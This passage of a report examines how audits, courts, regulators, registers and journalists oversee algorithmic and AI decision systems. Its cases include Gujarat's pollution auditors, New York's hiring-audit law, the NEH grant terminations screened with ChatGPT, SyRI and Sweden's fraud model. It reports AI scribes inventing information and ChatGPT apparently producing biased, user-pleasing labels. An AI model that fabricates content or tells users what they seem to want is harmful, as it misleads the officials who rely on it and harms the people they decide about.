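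Audit offices in other countries have begun similar work. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a facial recognition service that people will have to use to prove their identity for online government services. The ministry had relied on the vendor's test report, but its sample was too small and did not represent Ontario's population, so some groups might face more rejections or delays than the report suggested.

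The Ontario auditors also looked at how the province approved vendors of "AI scribes", which write notes of medical appointments. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no third-party audit report or recognised security certification. Evaluators had noticed errors in most of the approved vendors' notes, including invented information. Scribes don't decide anything about patients, but officials buying a fraud model could easily accept bids without outside audits too, which would defeat the purpose of requiring them.

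*Fastställande av SGI* (2026), by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, covers a much larger operation. It examines how the Social Insurance Agency determines the income on which it bases sickness and parental benefits, a decision the agency makes about nine million times a year. The auditors found, with some reservations, that more automation and better controls had made the process more efficient. The same agency stopped using its fraud model after journalists investigated it. Because an institution can run one system competently and another unfairly, an audit of one provides little evidence about the other.

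Australia's national audit office (ANAO) has been examining automated decisions at Centrelink, the welfare service behind Robodebt, and invited the public to submit evidence until late July 2026. Its audit plan, *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, includes oversight, risk management, transparency and quality assurance. The office says it has no role in judging the merits of government policy. Many audit offices have similar limits, which help keep them out of party politics but also mean that an agency could pass an audit while efficiently carrying out a harsh policy. These offices generally cannot audit banks or private employers.

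### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A contracted auditor who reports problems may lose the client. The best evidence on whether a different arrangement would help comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, those with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost as little as $200, less than the measurements themselves would cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

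Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They kept the old system for half of the factories and changed it in four ways for the others:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
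- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers called backchecks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the backchecks showed the readings to be.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups of factories at the same time and reported more truthfully in those under the new system, so it is unlikely that the experiment had merely attracted more honest people.

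The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. These factories had good reason to cut emissions, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and could now identify them.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. The backchecks serve the same purpose as planted errors, but Duflo and colleagues note that nobody has to plant anything, because pollution varies on its own and an auditor can't guess the correct reading without measuring. An auditor who does 15 audits a year, each with a 20% chance of a backcheck, has about a 96% chance of facing at least one in a year.

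Auditors in other fields face the same incentives. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners prefer lenient emissions testers, and that auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce lower-quality audits. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. However, the evidence for requiring clients to rotate auditors is mixed, because auditors also learn more about a client over time.

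Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But the scheme's use of a second auditor to check the first might work better for software than it did in Gujarat, because the second auditor can rerun the first one's calculation on the same data, whereas a factory's emissions change between visits.

But a backcheck can expose a dishonest auditor only if both auditors are supposed to get the same answer. In Gujarat, the law set limits for each pollutant. Auditors of hiring tools have more freedom, for example in choosing which group to compare the others with. Local Law 144 defines the impact ratio so that it can never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained a ratio above 1. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, so the city would have to specify the method before it could punish anyone for inaccuracy.

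The audited institution also controls the evidence. The technical agency in Gujarat could turn up and take its own sample, but an employer could give both auditors the same incomplete file. The backcheck would then confirm the first auditor's mistaken result. To prevent this, auditors would need to draw their own sample of applications directly from the hiring system.

The small number of auditors could be another difficulty. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11, three of which produced over half the reports. A city that barred one of those three for dishonesty might struggle to find a replacement.

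Random assignment and central payment would probably make algorithm auditors more honest, since auditors in every industry face much the same temptation to please their clients. It is less certain that employers or agencies would respond as the factories did. The factories faced penalties for exceeding a limit, while an employer in New York can publish an accurate but very poor impact ratio without having to change anything.

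### Audit-washing

Critics worry that weak audits do harm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance and lets a company claim credit for work it hasn't done. The term comes from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues.

One vendor said its New York audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't say how many applicants were in each group. An auditor announced that tools had "passed" even though the demographic details of most applicants were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the same auditor had failed anyone. The facial recognition company Clearview AI boasted of perfect accuracy on a test based on a civil liberties group's method. Raji and colleagues point out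 that accuracy didn't address the complaint that the company had collected people's photographs unlawfully.

An audit that wrongly clears a system can be worse than no audit. When a system has not been audited, a journalist or an applicant who suspects bias may ask questions about it. A clean report can discourage both, and a judge may give it more weight than it deserves.

Honest and critical auditors don't necessarily solve the problem. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. In 2020, the auditors' 89-page report called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and some of its decisions significant setbacks. Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but said it would not adopt all of them. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent, but asks whether an audit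 can count as a success if its most concrete result is a vague promise.

Defenders of audits have several replies. The German Marshall Fund expects good audits to do for algorithms what financial audits did for business in the twentieth century, and wants clear standards for them. Even a poor audit can give its critics useful information. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the missing data in New York only because the law required auditors to report how many people they left out. In Gujarat, where everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable, better incentives fixed much of the system within two years.

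These replies are convincing where outsiders can detect a bad audit. Doing so took researchers in New York hundreds of hours, and the Gujarat team had to pay for a second set of measurements. A small town that buys a scoring tool with a certificate will probably have neither researchers to check the audit nor a second set of measurements, so a bad audit may leave it worse off than no audit.

Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit's design matters more than its mere existence. They suggest that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose the auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. A public board could also set standards and discipline auditors who break them. Congress created such a board for financial auditors in 2002, after Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. There is some evidence that auditors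 whose work the board can inspect do better audits.

They also recommend asking narrow questions. An auditor who is asked "Is there bias?" can choose the most flattering measure. The question of whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law is harder to evade, and the answer is easier to act on. An auditor of the benefits agency might ask whether the model flags honest claimants with irregular earnings more than twice as often as other honest claimants.

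Auditors need enough access to answer the audit's question, and their tests should preferably be unannounced. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. A vendor that knows the date of a test could similarly prepare a special version of its software, so auditors should choose the day themselves and test whichever version the agency is using then.

Finally, someone has to act on the audit's findings. Most of the established audit schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, in fields from nursing homes to organic food, provide for recommendations, and some also require disclosure. A legislature could require the benefits agency to publish its reply to every audit within 60 days, saying which findings it accepts, when it will correct those problems, and why it rejects the other findings. It could also forbid the agency to stop anyone's payments based on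 a flag until the agency has corrected any fault the auditor classed as serious.

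## Courts and the right to challenge a decision

A court can order an agency to take steps that an auditor can only recommend. It can restore a claimant's benefits, and sometimes it can stop the agency from using the system that cut them off. But a court acts only when someone brings a case, and the person with the best case may not know that software was involved in the decision.

### What a challenge requires

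Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency stops a woman's payments because its fraud model flagged her irregular earnings. To challenge the decision, she first needs notice of it in time to respond. Calo and Citron point out that for years the US government wouldn't tell travellers whether they were on its No Fly List. Michigan's MiDAS system gave people only a few days to answer an accusation of fraud, according to *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024).

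A claimant who challenges an agency's decision needs to know the reasons for it. If the agency writes only that she is "high risk", she has nothing to dispute. If it writes that it counted a $900 loan from her sister as wages, she knows which bank statement to send. She also needs to see the evidence, in case the agency has mixed up her account with someone else's. Someone who can reverse the decision, and not just confirm that the software followed its rules, has to hear her case. Finally, she needs a remedy. Back payments may not be enough, because if the agency leaves the loan in her file as wages, the model may flag her again next month.

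American constitutional law already required much of this before agencies automated. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. In a 2008 article, "Technological Due Process", the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation was undermining such protections. According to Calo and Citron's summary, she found that systems ended people's benefits without explanation and kept no audit trail from which anyone could reconstruct the reason. Going to court was of limited use because people tend to believe a computer's findings.

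Citron proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems and that hearing officers explain in detail why they rely on a computer's output. She also criticised how courts decide which safeguards are worth paying for. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the person's interest, and how far a safeguard would reduce the risk of error, against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to examine a fraud model, and a claimant stands to lose $3,000. The fee is far more than her case alone could justify. But if the same fault affects 1,000 claimants with similar losses, $3 million is at stake, and one report could help them all.

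These constitutional rules bind only the government. A statute requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, but employers usually don't have to explain why they rejected an applicant.

### One decision or the whole system

A woman flagged for fraud because of irregular earnings could argue that the agency got her earnings wrong, or that it shouldn't treat irregular earnings as a sign of fraud. She can win the first argument with a bank statement, but for the second she needs evidence about thousands of other people, probably an expert, and a court that can review the agency's general policy. Organisations are often better placed to challenge a policy because they can pool money and compare their members' letters.

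If she wins only the first argument, the agency pays her but the model keeps flagging other people. Engstrom considers it well known that individual challenges to benefits decisions do little to fix systemic problems. A challenge to the system itself can do more. In the Arkansas home-care litigation, the disabled residents and their lawyers found errors the agency had missed, and a federal court then barred the state from using the system.

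### The grants that ChatGPT flagged

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, received termination letters. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructed how officials had chosen which grants to terminate.

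President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had rated each recent grant for its connection to DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting office under the president. Neither had any experience of government or of humanities grants. Fox took grants that the staff had rated "N/A" and gave ChatGPT a short description of each, with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation, in less than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he later testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

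ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature. An auditor might design a pair like that to test for racial bias, although these two real projects also differed in other ways. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied whatever reasons its users seemed to want. The words "at all" in the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, since nearly every history project relates to some culture.

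By law, the NEH's chair has the power to award grants, but must normally wait for the advice of an expert council. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare projects with no real connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside the agency's email system. One version cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT.

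Scholarly associations and authors sued over the terminations in May 2025. The government gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them revealed the use of ChatGPT. In December the judge ruled that the record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents. Before the plaintiffs could demand evidence, the judge had found that they hadn't shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. With the emails and spreadsheets now in evidence, she ruled on 7 May 2026 that DOGE had acted without legal authority and that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

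The government had argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the program only to bring out the context of each grant. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Nobody could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. She held that such classifications become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once officials adopt them. She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the software.

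A ruling by one district judge doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to reject. An official who adopts an AI's answer has made a decision, whether they checked the answer or copied it without reading it. Even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly, the terminations would still have been unlawful, because DOGE lacked the authority to end the grants and the government was punishing people for their views.

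The plaintiffs also had unusually good evidence. ChatGPT had written, for example, that a grant related to DEI because the book it funded "explores a Black-led project". Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, notes that such a "smoking gun" is extremely rare in constitutional litigation. American claimants who allege racial discrimination under the Constitution generally have to prove that officials intended it, which is much harder when a system produces only a number, as a fraud model that penalises certain postcodes does.

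The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters, notify every affected grant holder in writing and stop spending the money elsewhere on the basis of the terminations. She didn't order it to pay anyone immediately. Under American law, claims for money due under a federal contract mostly belong in a separate court, which can't strike down a policy. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports that judges in a different case that August similarly blocked a mass freeze of grants but said they couldn't force agencies to pay them out.

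### What other courts could see

South African judges could read the disputed rules because the government had put them in regulations. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income. Under regulations issued in 2022, people had to apply online, and software searched their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Applicants also had to appeal online.

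The grant had 16 million recipients at the start and 5.6 million by 2022, although the government estimated its target group at about 18.3 million people. These figures don't show how many people the software wrongly refused, since some may have found work or never applied. But a gap this large is hard to explain without a fault in the process.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and Wits University reported on 24 August 2026 that the case was about to go before the Supreme Court of Appeal. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order, so people who won in January 2025 could still be waiting to benefit more than a year and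 a half later.

The Dutch government's SyRI (short for "system risk indication") combined records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and didn't tell people when it had flagged them. When civil rights groups and others sued, the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt, so the judges had to rule without seeing them.

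The District Court of The Hague couldn't tell whether SyRI discriminated, and in February 2020 it counted that against the state. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that intrudes on private life must strike a fair balance between the intrusion and its purpose. The court held that the SyRI legislation failed this test, partly because no outsider could verify how the system worked. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government didn't appeal.

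This approach deals with secrecy better than requiring claimants to prove a fault, because it gives the state a reason to open its records. However, a court could strike down a fair and useful system because officials had described it badly. The people SyRI had flagged also learned little from the ruling about why they had been flagged.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered an individual's right to information about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet invoked its trade secrets.

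The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, because few people could understand either. It might be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

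The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national judges, in this case in Vienna, so it didn't examine the credit model or order the phone company to offer a contract. But the kind of explanation it described could help people challenge a whole system. If the benefits agency had to tell the woman with irregular earnings, and hundreds of others, that they wouldn't have been flagged if their earnings had been steady, a lawyer who collected the agency's letters could see the pattern without access to the model.

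### Why many faults never reach a judge

Suppose one in ten of the 4,900 honest people whom the hypothetical agency flags each year complains, and one in twenty of those who complain goes to court. That makes about 25 lawsuits a year. If the agency settles each for $2,000, it spends $50,000, which is probably less than the cost of rebuilding the model, and no judge rules on the model. Most of the other claimants may have stronger reasons to give up than to sue, such as a lack of money or a fear of drawing more attention from the fraud unit.

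Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can help. In the NEH case, the government argued that the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether it related to DEI. McMahon replied that the label's accuracy didn't matter, because the label alone had marked a grant for termination. She let the authors represent nearly all the affected grant holders. People harmed by a single threshold or prompt have a common complaint, so they can sue together more easily than people harmed by 200 caseworkers with different prejudices.

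Some faults cannot be challenged in court, however many people complain. The fraud model's flag may do no more than start an investigation, so there may be no decision for a claimant to appeal. Engstrom points out that American law deliberately stops judges from reviewing many enforcement choices, so that they don't second-guess an agency's priorities. An agency that used a biased model to choose whom to investigate might therefore face less scrutiny than one that used the same model to refuse claims.

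Even a successful lawsuit takes time. The NEH ruling came 13 months after the terminations. One of the plaintiffs, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won $60,000 to spend a year writing a book about a temple theft. That year ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment. If the benefits agency kept its model running during a 13-month case, it would wrongly flag about 5,300 more people. A judge can reduce this harm with a temporary order, but must decide on it early, when the agency still holds most of the evidence.

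Secrecy affects who sues. The NEH grant holders knew that they and hundreds of others had lost their grants in the same week, so they had good grounds for suspicion before they knew that ChatGPT was involved. A job applicant whom a screening tool ranks 300th receives only a rejection, which gives no similar grounds for suspicion.

Winning a case may also change little in practice. Calo and Citron reported in 2020 that New York was still using the algorithm that had failed in Arkansas, whose courts have no authority over New York. Governments can also try again with a new law. Dutch critics called a later bill on sharing data between authorities "Super SyRI", and parliament passed it in 2024. If a judge objects only to the lack of an explanation, the agency can comply by writing a better letter, without changing the model.

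More litigation does not always help. Engstrom warns that extra procedures can make a cautious government more cautious, and that well-funded groups exploit them more readily than poor ones. A landlords' association, which would have better lawyers than a benefits claimant, could use the same rights to delay a system that detects unsafe housing.

### Caputo's proposals for judicial review

Engstrom expects most disputes over government AI to end up in court under existing law, because legislatures are unlikely to pass broad new rules. He therefore wants scholars to work on adapting ordinary administrative law. Caputo offers three adaptations.

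The first is a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency uses in an administrative action. It would document the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which version was in use. American judges normally review an agency's decision on the record of what its officials considered, and the dossier would become part of that record. In the NEH case, a dossier that included the prompt would have saved the plaintiffs months of argument over missing documents. Fox probably wouldn't have written one, since he didn't tell the acting chair about ChatGPT. But if the law required a dossier, a judge would have a simple reason to suspend a decision made without one.

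Caputo would also require new process, such as public consultation, when an update to a model amounts to amending the rule it applies. Lowering the fraud threshold would clearly count, but retraining the model is harder to classify. Suppose the benefits agency retrains its model and the new version still flags 4,900 honest people, including 2,000 whom the old version would have cleared. The rule has changed for those 2,000 people, but a test based on the error rate would miss the update because the rate is the same. To detect the change, the agency would have to run both versions on the same claims and count how many results differ. It would also need to do this for its vendor's updates, which it may not know about.

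Caputo's third proposal is "deference to audit". In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Under the proposal, judges would give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited it against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. A judge would only have to verify that the audit met the standards, not understand the fraud model. This would give the agency a reason to pay for good audits.

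Courts that defer to audits may defer to weak ones. In New York, some auditors tested hiring tools on randomly generated scores, and a judge who saw only the summary might have been impressed. Suppose 20 of every 100 government systems have a serious fault, and an audit catches half of those and passes every sound system. Ninety systems pass, of which ten, or about 11%, are faulty. If the audit catches 90% of the faulty systems, 82 pass, of which two, or about 2%, are faulty. A pass from the better audit deserves a good deal of deference, but after a pass from the weaker one the risk of a serious fault is still 11%, down from 20%.

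The judge therefore has to know how good the audit is, a technical question much like the one deference was supposed to avoid. Fixed standards for audits would help, provided the audited agencies don't write them. Claimants' experts should also be able to rerun the tests on the agency's data, under a confidentiality order if necessary, and a judge could refuse to defer to an agency that won't allow this.

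Courts also shouldn't defer on the facts of a single case. The fraud model could pass an excellent audit with its 5% rate of wrong flags, and the woman whose sister lent her $900 would still be one of the 4,900 people it wrongly flagged.

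## Regulators, ombudsmen, legislatures and the press

A court has to wait for somebody to sue. Regulators, ombudsmen, legislative committees and journalists can investigate an algorithmic decision system without a lawsuit, although in practice many of them wait for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms political scientists still use for these two approaches. Overseers conduct "police patrols" when they routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work, and rely on "fire alarms" when they give other people ways to complain and respond to those complaints.

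McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators had good reasons to prefer "fire alarms", where they respond to complaints about agencies, to "police patrols", where they examine a sample of agencies' work themselves. Critics at the time thought Congress had stopped supervising federal agencies because it ran so few patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on work that turns out to be fine, and they miss whatever lies outside their sample. With an alarm, people who have a grievance do the searching at their own expense, and a legislator who helps them can expect their thanks.

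### Harms that nobody reports

Oversight that relies on complaints works best when people can see what has happened to them. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the New York City Council in May 2026, lists recent cases brought by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, including $5 million from three delivery apps that had broken the minimum pay rules. None of the listed cases came under Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software. A delivery worker can compare a payslip with the legal minimum, but an applicant rejected by such software has nothing to compare.

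Suppose a faulty tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants. One in 20 notices that the employer used a tool, one in ten of those suspects it, one in ten of those who suspect it contacts the city, and one in four of those contacts reaches the right office. The number of complaints that arrive is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 1.25$$

An official who receives one complaint about the tool would receive five if every contact reached the right office, and 100 if every applicant also knew about the tool. With only one complaint, the official could easily conclude that the tool is nearly harmless.

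Oversight bodies that look for problems without waiting for complaints can find ones that the people affected cannot notice. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits state and local government, examined how state agencies manage AI. The prison department was using it to monitor inmates' phone calls but had no plan to measure its error rate, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). Inmates will probably never find out if the software gets their words wrong. None of the agencies in the audit had periodically reviewed its AI for accuracy or fairness.

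### How New York City enforced its hiring law

The Comptroller has also audited a regulator, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144 and its requirement for yearly bias audits. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources to enforce the law, and had received few complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025, the period the Comptroller examined.

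The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

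The department had also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the data they had used. DLA Piper reports that the department neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor sought the help available from the city's technology office. A review by people who can't recognize a bad audit may be worse than no review, because a low count of problems can be falsely reassuring.

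Even the Comptroller's figure is weak evidence about employers as a whole. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Those lists left out any employer that had used a hiring tool but published no audit. The 17 violations are also only potential until somebody investigates them.

In its December 2025 report, the Comptroller's office called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and more use of the technology office's expertise. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found.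 The department cited a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the department had declined to look for that evidence.

In this case, one oversight body audited another. The Comptroller doesn't answer to the mayor, had the staff to repeat the department's work, and, as a politician, can gain from exposing a failure. But the office could only make recommendations, so the department was free to reject the proposals that would have changed the most. The audit did identify specific faults that a new commissioner could fix, where before there had been only a general suspicion about the law.

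### What changed in 2026

Levine became commissioner in January under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. By May his department was authorized to employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had filled only 409 of the posts. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department now also has a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its main interests. The law firm advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

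These changes make a lack of resources a much weaker excuse, but they aren't yet evidence that the department has begun looking for employers that ignore Local Law 144. The department also advertises the money it has won back, which gives it a reason to prefer pay cases, where every worker gets a cheque, to hiring cases, where it is hard to say who would have got the job.

Legislators have concentrated on ways for people to complain. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill from May, would create an office of AI oversight inside the department to run a complaints portal and recommend enforcement. Its summary refers to AI that breaks consumer protection laws, so a rejected job applicant may not be able to use the portal. The bill would help people who already suspect an algorithm, but most of the applicants in the example above never suspect one.

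In October the council held its first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that technology companies, worker advocates and former AI researchers took part, and one of the researchers warned of human extinction. Such a broad hearing can draw attention to AI, but it leaves little time to ask one department why it won't investigate 17 possible violations.

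### Powers to demand records, stop a system or impose a fine

Overseers differ most in what they can do after they find a fault. The details vary by country, but this is the usual pattern.

| Overseer | Demand records | Stop a system | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's consumer and worker department | Yes, by subpoena | By asking a court | It can seek penalties |
| EU data protection authority | Yes | Yes, by banning the use of personal data | Yes, but countries may exempt public bodies |
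| Ombudsman | Usually | No | No |
| US inspector general | Yes | No | No |
| Legislative committee | Often, by subpoena | No, though the legislature can change the law or the budget | No |
| Journalist | Only through freedom-of-information laws | No | No |

For a public agency, the power to stop a system matters more than the power to fine. Fining the hypothetical benefits agency would move money from one public account to another without stopping the 4,900 wrong flags. For a company, the size of the fine matters, and the maximum under Local Law 144 is small for a large bank.

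The strongest American example of an order to stop using a system is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid. The commission accused the pharmacy chain of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, and in December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology in its shops for five years. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency abandoned its fraud model in 2025 after the data protection authority became involved.

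An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends a remedy. New York's nearest equivalent is its elected Public Advocate, whose *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026) argues that the city should act early and proposes principles for governing AI. Ombudsmen can't enforce their advice, but they have advantages over a court. Complaining is free, and the ombudsman can object to treatment that is lawful but unfair. The woman whose $900 loan the benefits agency counted as wages could afford an ombudsman when she couldn't afford a lawyer. If many claimants complained to the same office, its staff could also investigate the model. (Ombudsmen in Australia and the Netherlands both investigated the debts in the two scandals that follow.)

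Inspectors general work inside American federal agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department had written policies on AI but needed to do more to ensure staff used it properly. Legislative committees can ask broader questions. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines British government spending, complained that departments had been slow to disclose their algorithms.

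### Public registers

The committee was complaining about a register of algorithms, which is a public list of the systems that government bodies use, ideally with each one's purpose, data, known error rates and a way to complain. A register could make complaint-based oversight work, because people could learn from it that there is something to complain about. It also helps journalists and lawyers, who can't request documents about a system they have never heard of.

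Registers depend on agencies to report their own systems, and many agencies don't. British central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithms since 2024, but the Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records by January 2025. The American federal inventory has similar gaps.

New York City has published a list of its agencies' algorithmic tools every year since 2023. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026) announced a record number of tools from a record number of agencies. Six months later, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the state Comptroller still found no complete inventory, partly because the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A list can grow every year and still be incomplete, and the total alone doesn't show whether agencies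 have become more honest or are using more software.

An outsider can estimate how much is missing by compiling a second list from another source. If *a* systems are on the register, *b* on the second list and *c* on both, the total is roughly

$$\frac{ab}{c}$$

Suppose a city registers 60 systems, and a researcher finds 50 in its purchasing records, 20 of which are on the register. The register therefore seems to hold 40% of the city's systems, which suggests a total of about 150. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other. But if staff use a free chatbot, as the officials who cancelled American humanities grants might have done, it appears on neither list, so the true total could well be higher.

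Even a complete register won't alert people to problems if nobody reads it. A claimant whose payments have stopped is unlikely to search a government spreadsheet for the cause. The benefits agency could print the system's register entry and the address for complaints on every letter that results from a flag. This would cost almost nothing, and in the hiring example the equivalent step would increase complaints twentyfold.

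In November 2025 the New York City Council voted 48 to 0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. Under *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office would assess city agencies' algorithmic tools before they go into use, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. It was due to exist by June 2026. Route Fifty reported in September that City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

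### The Swedish investigation

Journalists can sometimes carry out a review that official overseers have neglected, or publicise one that everybody ignored. They did the second with the Swedish fraud model. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* began investigating it, the Social Insurance Agency refused to explain fully how the model worked. The reporters instead obtained data that a government inspectorate had collected for its own review. The data covered about 6,000 claims from 2017 for a benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. The model had selected most of these claims for investigation, and the agency had picked around 1,000 at random.

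The random claims made the analysis possible because they show how often each group makes mistakes or cheats, whether or not the model flags the claim. If women and men had equal error rates among the random claims, but the model selected women twice as often, women's behaviour could not explain the difference. The reporters found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree.

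The inspectorate had warned in 2018 that the model didn't treat people equally, but the agency disputed the analysis. In 2020 a data protection officer who had worked at the agency warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people in this way. The external inspectorate and an insider had both raised the problem years before journalists did, but their warnings didn't get the publicity of a newspaper story.

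The press is an unreliable check. Reporters choose stories that readers will follow, and few newsrooms can afford a statistician. Reporters also depend on freedom-of-information laws, which seldom cover private firms, so a bank could decline to answer questions about its model.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

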